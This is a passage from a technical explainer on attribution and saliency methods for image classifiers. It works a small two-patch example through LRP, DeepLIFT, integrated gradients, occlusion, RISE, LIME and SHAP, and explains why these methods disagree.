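In the running example, the only neuron has a relevance of 0.7, and the patches contribute 1 and 0.2. They therefore receive 0.7 × 1/1.2 = 0.583 and 0.7 × 0.2/1.2 = 0.117. A common variant treats the bias as another input, so the denominator becomes 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The patches then receive 1 and 0.2, and the bias receives −0.5. Both versions conserve relevance, but in the second the patches' shares add up to 1.2 instead of the score of 0.7.

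Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition connects the two approaches. It applies a separate Taylor expansion to each neuron, which makes root points easy to calculate. Each redistribution rule then corresponds to a choice of root. The nearest root in the example is (0.65, −0.15), which gives each patch a share of 0.35, but a brightness of −0.15 is impossible. Searching only along the line from the image to black gives the root (0.417, 0.083) and shares of 0.583 and 0.117, which match those from LRP without the bias. The general form of this second rule divides relevance only among inputs that raised the neuron's activation.

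Montavon and colleagues proved that these rules conserve relevance and never assign negative shares in networks with one layer of ReLUs and no positive biases. They tested the rules on such a network, trained to output 100 if an image of two handwritten digits contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Even in this small network, an ordinary Taylor expansion around a nearby root left a large part of the score in the remainder, while deep Taylor decomposition distributed all of it, as the proof requires. In deeper networks, the relevance of a neuron is not a known function of the layer below, so the method has to use a model of that function instead.

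Allowing no negative shares is a serious restriction because it means assuming that no pixel counts against the class. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold in their experiments.

### DeepLIFT and modified gradients

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the image and a reference image and explains the difference in score. If a ReLU is on for the reference and off for the image, its gradient at the image is zero, even though switching it off may have changed the score. DeepLIFT therefore replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output between reference and image, divided by the change in its input. Later work calls this the Rescale rule.

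Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on 200-letter DNA sequences, which belonged to the positive class only if they contained both GATA and CAGATG. In their example, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, added an option that treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately, to reveal dependencies that other methods miss.

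Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT are closely related to gradient times input. All three methods run backpropagation, multiply the result by the input or by the input minus the reference, and differ only in the slope they use at each nonlinear unit. The table gives these slopes for a unit with function f, where z is its input for the image and z̄ its input for the reference. LRP here means ε-LRP, the version that counts the bias as an input. In the running example, z = 0.7 and z̄ = −0.5.

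| Method | Slope at a nonlinear unit | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), black reference | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.7 |

The proof covers networks built from weighted sums and nonlinear units, without steps that multiply two signals. If all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, f(z)/z equals the ordinary slope and ε-LRP is gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown. If the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference. In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore produce the same map.

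Outside these conditions, ε-LRP can give strange results. For example, a sigmoid unit, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. For an input of 0.01, ε-LRP divides the output by the input and uses a slope of about 50, when the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with such units, and suspected that these large ratios concentrate the attribution on a few inputs.

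DeepLIFT's shares can add up to the wrong total when a function involves multiplication. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), which equals 2 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With a zero reference, the modified gradient gives each input a share of 2, for a total of 4. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper has a separate rule for products that splits the joint effect equally and would give each input a share of 1. This restores the correct total, but the equal split is a convention that the function does not require.

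Vision transformers contain many such products. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's values, break conservation in LRP because their multipliers depend on the image. Several recent methods, including the paper's own, treat these multipliers as constants. The resulting map explains the network with its attention pattern held fixed, so it doesn't show why the network attended to one patch rather than another. One of the paper's new rules located objects better than every method it was compared with on the transformer ViT-B/16, but as with gradient maps, accurate localisation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

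### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Their example consists of

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The functions f and g are equal for all inputs. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. LRP without the bias gives the same two pairs. In ReLU networks, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, so it gives 3 and −1 for both functions and the objection does not apply to it. Different shares for f and g might be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a particular network carries out its calculation, but the difference is an artefact for someone who asks what the output depends on.

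Integrated gradients, the remedy for saturation described earlier, avoids it by using only true gradients, which do not depend on how one writes the function down. It multiplies the average gradient along the straight line from the reference to the image by the distance between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (r + t(x − r)) dt.

In the running example with a black reference, the combined brightness at a fraction t of the way from the reference to the image is 1.2t. The ReLU is off until the brightness reaches 0.5, at t = 0.417, and both derivatives are 1 for the remaining 0.583 of the path. The two pixels' shares are 1 × 0.583 = 0.583 and 0.2 × 0.583 = 0.117, which add up to 0.7, exactly the rise in the score.

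DeepLIFT gives the same result because the network has only one nonlinear unit. In deeper networks the two methods can differ, although Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation. For the product above, integrated gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67, which correctly add up to 2.

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking that the two match and adding steps if they don't. Integrated gradients therefore takes up to a few hundred times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

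### Why a correct total does not make the shares correct

Completeness means that the shares add up to S(x) − S(r). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this lets us read each attribution as a portion of the change in the output. The attributions are then in units of class score, so 0.3 means 0.3 points. Completeness also rules out maps like gradient times input in the running example, where the shares add up to 1.2 points but the class score changes by only 0.7.

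Infinitely many maps are complete, meaning that their pixel shares add up to the class score. Montavon and colleagues mention one that divides the score equally among all pixels and another that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues warn that this property alone doesn't guarantee that a map is unique or meaningful. In their counterexample, the shares add up correctly but all have the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against the class.

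More serious methods also split relevance differently. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, so that its output and relevance are both 2. The basic LRP rule gives the inputs 3 and −1. The αβ-rule, a family of LRP rules, assigns α times the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions and −β times that relevance to the negative ones. Conservation requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 the shares are 2 and 0, and with α = 2 and β = 1 they are 4 and −2. All three pairs add up to 2, but they differ in whether the second input counts against the output and by how much.

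Deep Taylor decomposition justified only one case of the αβ family, α = 1, β = 0. *Playing the Network Backward* derives the whole family, as well as plain gradients, from games in which two players trace paths from the output back to the pixels and the turn passes to the opponent at negative weights. Because this derivation works for every α and β, users cannot use it to choose between values.

For integrated gradients, the corresponding choice is the path. If we brighten patch a first and then b, the score rises by 0.5 and then by 0.2, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 0.2. In the opposite order, brightening b from 0 to 0.2 has no effect, and a gets the entire 0.7. Both results are complete and use only true gradients.

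Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with a symmetry axiom. It says that two inputs should get equal shares if swapping them never changes the function and their values are equal in both the image and the reference. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always satisfies this axiom, but averaging over all the orders in which inputs can be switched from their reference values to their image values also satisfies it. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero reference, integrated gradients gives the whole score to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. The average over orders gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

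Later work derives the same formula from other sets of axioms, including those in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, takes this agreement as support for integrated gradients, but points out that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are therefore a good reason to prefer the straight line to an arbitrary curve, but they do not show that the network's calculation contains a quantity such as "the share of pixel 17" for the method to measure.

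Completeness also makes a pixel's share depend on the rest of the picture. Shrikumar and colleagues describe two inputs that feed a sigmoid unit. If only the first has a value of 100, its share of the output is 0.5. If both have that value, each gets 0.25, because the output was already at its limit and the two inputs must split the same total. A dog's ear could likewise lose half its share because the muzzle came into view. They recommend explaining the score before the final sigmoid or softmax, but as with plain gradients, this helps only at that last step.

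### Changing how the image is stored

A product with the input depends on which brightness the computer stores as zero. Suppose the running example stores each brightness as x − 1, so that black is −1 and white is 0. The image (1, 0.2) becomes (0, −0.8). Raising the bias from −0.5 to 1.5 makes up for the shift, since

max(0, 0 − 0.8 + 1.5) = 0.7.

The picture, the weights, the score and the gradient, (1, 1), are the same as before, but gradient times input changes from (1, 0.2) to (0, −0.8). The bright patch, which had the larger share, now has none, and the dim patch counts against the class.

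In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made this change to a network that recognises handwritten digits. They stored pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusted the first layer's biases so that all outputs stayed the same. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps as before, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gave different ones. Integrated gradients with a black reference also gave the same maps, because the value for black shifted with the encoding.

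They then added a different constant to each pixel position, again adjusting the biases to match. By choosing these constants, they could make a hand-drawn cat appear on the map for a digit, even in integrated gradients with a "black" reference. Among the reference methods, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that derives its root points from data statistics.

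The cat depends on how Kindermans and colleagues define black. After each shift, they filled the reference with the lowest pixel value in the shifted data. When the shift varies by position, a uniform image in the new encoding no longer corresponds to a uniform black image in the old one. Shifting the reference by the same constants as the image keeps the differences x_i − r_i, and therefore the map, unchanged. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists as an axiom that attributions should stay the same when the image and the reference are rescaled or shifted together and the model is adjusted to match.

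The experiment is therefore a sound objection to any method that treats zero as "nothing there" without checking what image it represents. Gradient times input always does this, and because zero means white in the new encoding, it estimates the change from a white image even though the user did not ask for that. The problem can also arise by accident. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training images from a photograph before passing it to the network, so a reference of zeros represents a flat image of that colour.

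### The reference as part of the question

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a reference by comparing it to how people assign blame. To call something a cause, people compare what happened with what would have happened without it, so an explanation always involves an alternative. On this view, different references give different maps because each reference corresponds to a different question, just as "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions.

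This is a good answer to the objection that depending on a reference is itself a defect. The running example shows how much the question matters, even when the method is always integrated gradients.

| Reference | Its score | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.7 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| White (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

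Patch b raises the score relative to a black reference and lowers it relative to a grey one, so a reader can't interpret its red or blue colour in a heatmap without knowing which reference was used.

The defence gives weaker support for treating any one reference as the natural choice. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a reference that scores close to zero and carries no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition. The first condition rules out grey and white in the table, but not the image (0, 0.5), which also scores zero and gives shares of 1 and −0.3. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also meets the second condition. One of their reasons for preferring black is that it may show edges more cleanly, which concerns how the map looks rather than what the classifier does.

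A black reference is a particularly poor way to represent the object's absence when the object itself is dark. Every method in this family multiplies by x_i − r_i, so a perfectly black pixel always gets a share of zero. In a photograph of a black dog in snow, the snow would get practically the whole score, however much the network relied on the dog's outline and coat. Checking the reference's score would not reveal the problem, because a black image contains no dog and would probably score low.

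The choice of reference also affects the signs of the shares. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black reference to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive shares and their interiors negative ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. If the lesion is darker than its surroundings, a negative interior could instead mean that the network used the lesion's darkness as evidence for disease. For example, if the score is 1 minus the brightness of a single pixel, darkness is evidence for disease, and a pixel with brightness 0.2 gets a share of −0.2 measured from black but 0.8 measured from white.

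Averaging the shares over many references, such as a sample of real photographs, avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) lists two such methods: expected gradients, based on integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP, based on DeepLIFT. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives that the averaged shares add up to the score minus the average score of the references. In the example, averaging over the black and grey references gives shares of 0.54 and −0.09, which total 0.45.

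An average over typical photographs is a reasonable way to show which of this image's differences from the usual ones affect the score, but it can hide shares of opposite sign. The −0.09 for patch b combines a positive share measured from black with a larger negative share measured from grey, and a reader who sees only this near-zero value could easily conclude that the patch hardly matters.

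## How occlusion maps measure the effect of covering part of an image

An occlusion map shows how much a classifier's output changes when parts of the image are covered. Like integrated gradients, occlusion needs a reference, in this case the pixels that cover the original ones. It measures the effect by running the classifier again on the covered image instead of calculating it from derivatives, so it works on any classifier that takes an image and returns a score, even if the user has no access to its weights.

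### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in 2013 to find out whether a network recognises an object itself or only its surroundings. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Cover a square part of the photograph with grey.
2. Run the network on the result, and record the probability of the correct class and the most probable class.
3. Move the square and repeat until it has visited the whole photograph.
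4. Draw one map of the recorded probabilities and another of the recorded classes, placing each value at the position of the square.

Their first example is a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. The network still predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball. In the second photograph, the correct class was "car wheel", and its probability fell most when the square hid the wheel. The third photograph shows a dog, which Bau identifies as an Afghan hound, along with other objects. The probability of the correct class fell when the square hid the dog.

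Zeiler and Fergus also recorded which late feature map responded most strongly to each photograph with nothing covered. In the car picture, that map responded to text on the car, and in the hound picture, it responded to faces. In both cases the class depended most on a different region, so a strong response inside the network is a poor guide to what matters for the output.

They concluded that the network does locate objects. Three photographs are a small sample, but sliding the square across each image provides a control. The same grey square had little effect over most of the pomeranian picture, so the large drop at the face can't be a general reaction to grey squares.

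Their maps show the probability that remains with the square in place, so low values mark important regions. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, define the map by the difference from the original output instead. Applied to the class score, the effect of a region R is

D(R) = S(x) − S(x with R replaced).

A positive D(R) means that the score was higher with the region's original content than with the fill. When the scores are probabilities, as they were for Zeiler and Fergus, a drop for "pomeranian" may partly reflect a rise in the score for "tennis ball".

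### Cost, patch size and stride

A patch of k × k pixels has (n − k + 1)² possible positions in an image of n × n pixels, and testing each position takes one forward pass. For a 10 × 10 patch and a 224 × 224 image, that is 215² = 46,225 forward passes, whereas a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. In *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, Zhou and Kainz (2018) found that VGG-16 took 3.3 seconds to process 160 images on a graphics processor of the time. At that speed, the occlusion map would take about 16 minutes.

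Moving the square several pixels at a time reduces the number of passes. With a 64-pixel square and a stride (the distance moved each time) of 8 pixels, there are 21 positions in each direction. That requires 441 passes, or about nine seconds at the same speed. The resulting map is coarser, with one value for every eight pixels in each direction.

Patch size affects what the map measures. A small patch may hide so little of an ear or a wheel that the classifier still recognises it. A large patch can hide the whole object, but it blurs small details on the map. Every patch position that touches a small decisive detail gets a high value, so the detail appears as a blot the size of the patch. The map also can't separate two details that the patch usually hides together.

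Mokuwe and colleagues used a search procedure to choose the position and size of each new square, from 50 to 150 pixels, by fitting a statistical model to the drops measured so far. About 200 runs were usually enough. They report better maps than a regular grid produces, but they scored each map by how much of it fell inside a box around the object, which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### How the fill changes the result

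For a linear classifier, S = Σ w_i x_i + b, replacing the values in a region R by fill values r_i changes only the terms that belong to R. The drop is therefore

D(R) = Σ w_i (x_i − r_i), summed over the region.

Since the weights are the gradient, this equals gradient times (input − fill). Occlusion and first-order Taylor methods can differ only where the classifier is nonlinear between the original image and the covered one.

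The running example, S = max(0, a + b − 0.5) with a = 1 and b = 0.2, has a score of 0.7. Covering a with black leaves a combined brightness of 0.2, below the 0.5 needed to activate the ReLU, so the score falls to 0. Covering b with black lowers the score to 0.5. The table also includes two other fills.

| Fill | Drop from covering a | Drop from covering b |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
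| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| White (1) | 0 | −0.8 |

When the patches are covered with black, patch a has the larger effect and both patches support the class. Covering a with white does nothing because it is already white, but covering b with white raises the score to 1.5, so b now has the larger effect and counts against the class.

The grey and white rows match the shares from integrated gradients because the ReLU stays on throughout, so the classifier behaves like a linear one. The black row doesn't match because each of its drops includes the 0.2 that depends on both patches being present, so the drops add up to 0.9 although the score is only 0.7.

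No fill for the covered region is neutral in general. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and Fong and Vedaldi considered an average colour, random noise and blur. Blur looks more natural than a hard-edged square, but it removes less information. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the coarse shapes that survive the blur.

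### Regions that can stand in for each other

Occlusion avoids one cause of saturation, because covering a region is a large change and a gradient describes only a tiny one. But it can fail in a similar way. When both patches are fully bright in the earlier saturating classifier, S = min(1, a + b), covering either one with black leaves a combined brightness of 1, so the score does not change. An occlusion map that covers one patch at a time is therefore blank, like the gradient map, even though covering both patches lowers the score from 1 to 0.

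The blank map correctly shows that the classifier doesn't need either patch while the other is visible, but it isn't evidence that the patches don't matter. In a photograph of a dog, for example, either ear might be enough for the class, so hiding only one would have no effect. A larger square would reveal the ears' importance only if they were close enough together for it to cover both.

The opposite error occurs when the classifier needs both regions. If S = min(a, b), covering either patch removes the entire score of 1, so the two drops add up to twice the score.

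Testing every combination of regions would avoid both errors, but a 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 560 trillion. Practical methods either sample combinations or search for a revealing one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarise the results. Four of these methods are widely used for images.

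### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues cover random parts of the image thousands of times. For each mask, RISE keeps each cell of a 7 × 7 grid with a probability of one half and blacks out the others. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which blurs the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount. A pixel's value is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel:

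value(u) = Σ_i f(x · M_i) M_i(u) / (N × E[M]),

where f is the classifier's output, N the number of masks, M_i(u) the visibility of pixel u in mask i, and E[M] the average visibility. Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because masking each pixel separately could provoke erratic outputs and would require far more samples.

In the saturating example, RISE finds both patches. If either a or b is visible, the score is 1 whether or not the other is visible, so both get a value of 1. A third patch that has no effect on the score gets 0.75, the average over all four combinations of a and b. Only differences between values within a RISE map are therefore informative.

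One photograph in the RISE paper shows several sheep, and the network also detected a cow in it. The RISE map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. That is plausible, but the map only locates the animal and can't confirm the reason.

RISE needs no gradients and isn't limited to square regions. It took 4,000 runs per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. Some maps still had background noise because even thousands of masks are only a small sample of the possible masks.

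### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi search for a single revealing mask. It assigns each pixel a number m between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 replaces it fully. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to remove the class while covering as little as possible, so the mask minimises

λ Σ (1 − m_u) + f_c(masked image),

where f_c is the output for the class and λ sets the price of covering a pixel. In the preservation game, the aim is to keep the class while showing as little as possible.

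The two games can produce different masks for the same classifier. In the saturating example, the deletion game covers both patches if λ is below 0.5, so its mask shows everything that supports the class. The preservation game requires a combined brightness of only 1, so it may keep a, b, or half of each, and its mask shows just one sufficient selection.

Anyone can check a finished mask by applying it and rerunning the classifier. In a photograph of a truck, covering a box chosen from the learned mask greatly reduced the probability of "truck". Covering the rear bumper, which another saliency method had highlighted, raised that probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

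The search requires gradients and takes about 300 rounds of forward and backward passes. It can also produce masks that rely on quirks of the network. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the target, a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift the image slightly during the search. These restrictions make the masks more sensible, but a smooth, compact region on the map is then partly a result of the settings.

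### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced for classifiers of any kind, fits a simple model to the results of many occlusions. As *GLIME* (2023) describes the version for images, it first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels. It then switches random sets of superpixels off, runs the classifier on each result and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are on. The fit minimises

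average of [π(z) × (f(z) − Σ v_j z_j)²] + λ Σ v_j²,

where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is on and 0 if it is off, and π(z) is a weight that can favour images close to the original. The fitted v_j are the attributions.

In the saturating example, the four possible images score 0, 1, 1 and 1. If LIME weights them equally and fits a linear model with a constant term and no penalty, each patch gets a coefficient of 0.5. LIME therefore detects both patches, but the linear model's predictions are off by 0.25 on all four images, because no linear model can express the rule that either patch is enough.

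LIME usually needs 1,000 runs or more. Its superpixels follow visible edges better than squares do, but Petsiuk and colleagues object that they may not match the regions the classifier uses. If a superpixel contains both a dog's nose and the wall behind it, LIME gives both the same attribution.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory. A region's attribution is the change in output when that region appears, averaged over all the orders in which regions could appear. In the running example with a black fill, averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for a and 0.1 for b, which add up to the score of 0.7.

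With two patches, LIME with equal weights gives the same values as SHAP. The methods differ when there are three patches and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. SHAP then gives each patch one third. LIME gives each one quarter, because revealing a patch changes the score only when both others are hidden, which is true of a quarter of the combinations. SHAP's values add up to 1 and LIME's to 0.75.

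Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning shares, Shapley values, has a certain set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating these values exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large numbers of regions. An approximation called Kernel SHAP uses a LIME-like regression and assumes that features are independent and the model is linear. The first assumption doesn't hold well for photographs, where neighbouring regions usually resemble each other, and the second doesn't hold well for neural networks.

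*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes plain occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination, the one in which all the other regions are visible, and calls this estimate unbiased if the covered features are independent of the rest. If that refers to statistical independence, the saturating example contradicts it. The brightness of the two patches could vary independently across the training images, and occlusion would still give each patch 0 where SHAP gives 0.5. The bias depends on whether the classifier adds up the regions' contributions or combines them in some other way.

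### Classifiers that respond to the cover

All these methods run the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, such as photographs with grey squares or black holes. Training doesn't guarantee sensible outputs for such images, and the classifier may respond to the cover as though it were an object. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon.

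Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out squares of 16 × 16 pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a flatworm in the original photograph but predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling once some squares were black. It misclassified the image whether the black squares hid the most important parts, the least important parts or a random selection. When they blacked out half of each image at random, predictions across the dataset became concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares resemble. Replacing pixels with a fixed value "does not necessarily remove information", as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

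Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on the same network with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would, so a LIME map of this network depended about as much on the fill as on the photograph. Other fixed colours and random pixels gave much the same bias as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise what completely blurred photographs showed.

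Most of these tests used many scattered squares, so they are more relevant to LIME and RISE than to a single sliding square, but a single cover can also cause problems. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in more than 21,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 often changed its predictions about the other objects. Some changes may be legitimate, since a person is good evidence that a skateboard is nearby. But a vision transformer that received no information from the same areas changed its predictions less, which suggests that the black areas themselves caused some of the changes.

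Vision transformers allow this comparison because one can leave out the tokens for a region. Jain and colleagues found that without those tokens, a small transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. They also trained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, which removed most of the bias. However, an occlusion map of the retrained network doesn't explain the original one.

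Blacking out pixels instead of dropping tokens can also distort a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumour". When irrelevant areas were blacked out, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions also shifted towards "healthy" across the dataset when the central areas, where tumours were most likely to be, were left uncovered. An occlusion map for such a classifier could mark healthy tissue as evidence for a tumour.

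To correct the bias with little computation, Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its class scores, so that predictions for partly covered images match those for the originals. Across several medical datasets, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or modifying the transformer to ignore covered patches. Their measure of bias compares how often the network predicts each class with and without covers, so a classifier could match these frequencies and still give wrong outputs for individual images. They also fit the adjustment to reproduce the original prediction even when the cover hides the tumour, where an occlusion map should show a large drop.

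### Inpainting and its own influence on the map

Another remedy is to fill the covered area with realistic content. Zhou and Kainz describe an early version, prediction difference analysis, whose inventors argued that a grey patch gives the network new information. The method draws several possible fills from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels and averages the resulting probabilities. With ten fills for each position, it took about 172 minutes per photograph on VGG-16. The statistical model was a normal distribution, which Zhou and Kainz consider a poor model of natural images.

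Generative inpainting models, neural networks trained to complete pictures, produce much more convincing fills. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built one into three existing attribution methods. They report more plausible images, better results on three accuracy measures and less sensitivity to the methods' settings. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical uses, such as replacing a lesion with realistic healthy tissue. A radiologist would want to know what the classifier would have predicted without the lesion, and this replacement tests that better than a black square does.

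Covert and colleagues also show that, if one averages over possible fills for the covered region, one must draw them from their distribution given the rest of the image to be consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The drop in score then reflects the information the region adds to the visible part of the image.

When an inpainting model fills the covered region, the change in the classifier's output does not measure how much the classifier relies on that region's pixels. If one of a dog's eyes is covered, a good inpainting model will probably draw another eye, so the output will barely change even if the classifier relies heavily on eyes.

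The map also depends on which inpainting model the user chooses. Suppose one model fills a gap with the brightness of the neighbouring patch and another always fills it with mid-grey. In the running example, the first gives drops of 0.7 for a and −0.8 for b, and the second gives 0.5 and −0.3. The classifier is the same in both cases, and each fill could be realistic for some collection of images.

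*Inpainting Insights* (2026) presents LILI, a form of LIME that fills superpixels using the inpainting model LaMa, whereas an earlier variant used DeepFill. LILI also lets the user enlarge the covered area beyond the superpixel. This is sensible because an inpainting model may be able to redraw an object from a thin rim left visible.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to replace regions with content that fits the classifier's second choice of class. It tests only suitable classes because Stable Diffusion fails to draw some that differ only in fine details. It also never replaces more than half of the image, because Stable Diffusion often adds a new object when filling larger gaps. A change in the classifier's output may then come from that object rather than from the loss of the old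 content. It therefore helps to look at the filled images before trusting the map and, if the result matters, to repeat the measurement with a second inpainting model.

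## Why the methods disagree and why removal scores do not settle it

The table lists the results of all three families of methods for the running example, S = max(0, a + b − 0.5) with a = 1 and b = 0.2, along with what each result measures.

| Method | Patch a | Patch b | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the score rise if this patch gets slightly brighter? |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.2 | How far would the score fall if this patch faded to black and the slope never changed? |
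| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.583 | 0.117 | How much does this patch add to the score while the whole image brightens evenly from black? |
| Black occlusion | 0.7 | 0.2 | How far does the score fall if this patch alone turns black? |
| White occlusion | 0 | −0.8 | How far does the score fall if this patch alone turns white? |

These numbers are all correct and can be checked by hand. Yet patch b is as important as patch a according to the gradient and a fifth as important according to integrated gradients. With white occlusion, b is the only patch that matters, and it counts against the class. More computation would not bring the rows closer together, because each method defines "important" differently.

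Two theorems limit how well we could answer several of these questions at once using the scores from a single method, even a better one.

### Why a complete map must change with the image

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no saliency map can in general have both of two properties that people often want. One is completeness, which they define more broadly than usual. It requires a fixed rule that recovers the class score from the map and the image or, for methods with a reference, the difference between the image's score and the reference's. Adding up the shares is one such rule.

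The other property is weak dependence on the input. A ReLU network divides all possible images into regions and behaves like a single linear model within each. A map is weakly dependent if it is the same for every image in a region, so it depends only on the weights and bias of that region's linear model. Plain gradients have this property, whereas integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition are complete.

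The two properties conflict because a map has too few numbers. Within a region, the score is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + c, which has d weights and one constant. A map that stays the same throughout the region can yield the right score for every image there only if it encodes all d + 1 of these numbers, but it has room for d. In the running example, the gradient would still be (1, 1) if the bias were −0.3 instead of −0.5, although the score would be 0.9 instead of 0.7. The gradient and the image together therefore don't determine the score. (One could cheat by interleaving the digits of two numbers to make one, so the argument also needs the map to change continuously with the weights.)

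A complete map therefore has to change within a region, even though the classifier's sensitivities are constant there. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) are all in the second region, where the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a zero reference, integrated gradients gives them attributions of (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). The larger attribution goes to x₂ at the first point and x₁ at the third, and the two are equal at the second.

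Their function is zero wherever only one input exceeds 1, and no ReLU network can reproduce such sudden jumps exactly. The objection doesn't depend on the jumps, though. The function

x₁ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 max(0, x₂ − 1)

is continuous, agrees with theirs in both regions and has the same integrated gradients at all three points.

Srinivas and Fleuret call these attributions counter-intuitive, and they are if read as sensitivities. But they make sense as shares of the 6 points, because x₂ has three times the weight of x₁ for two thirds of the way from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) and so should get the larger share.

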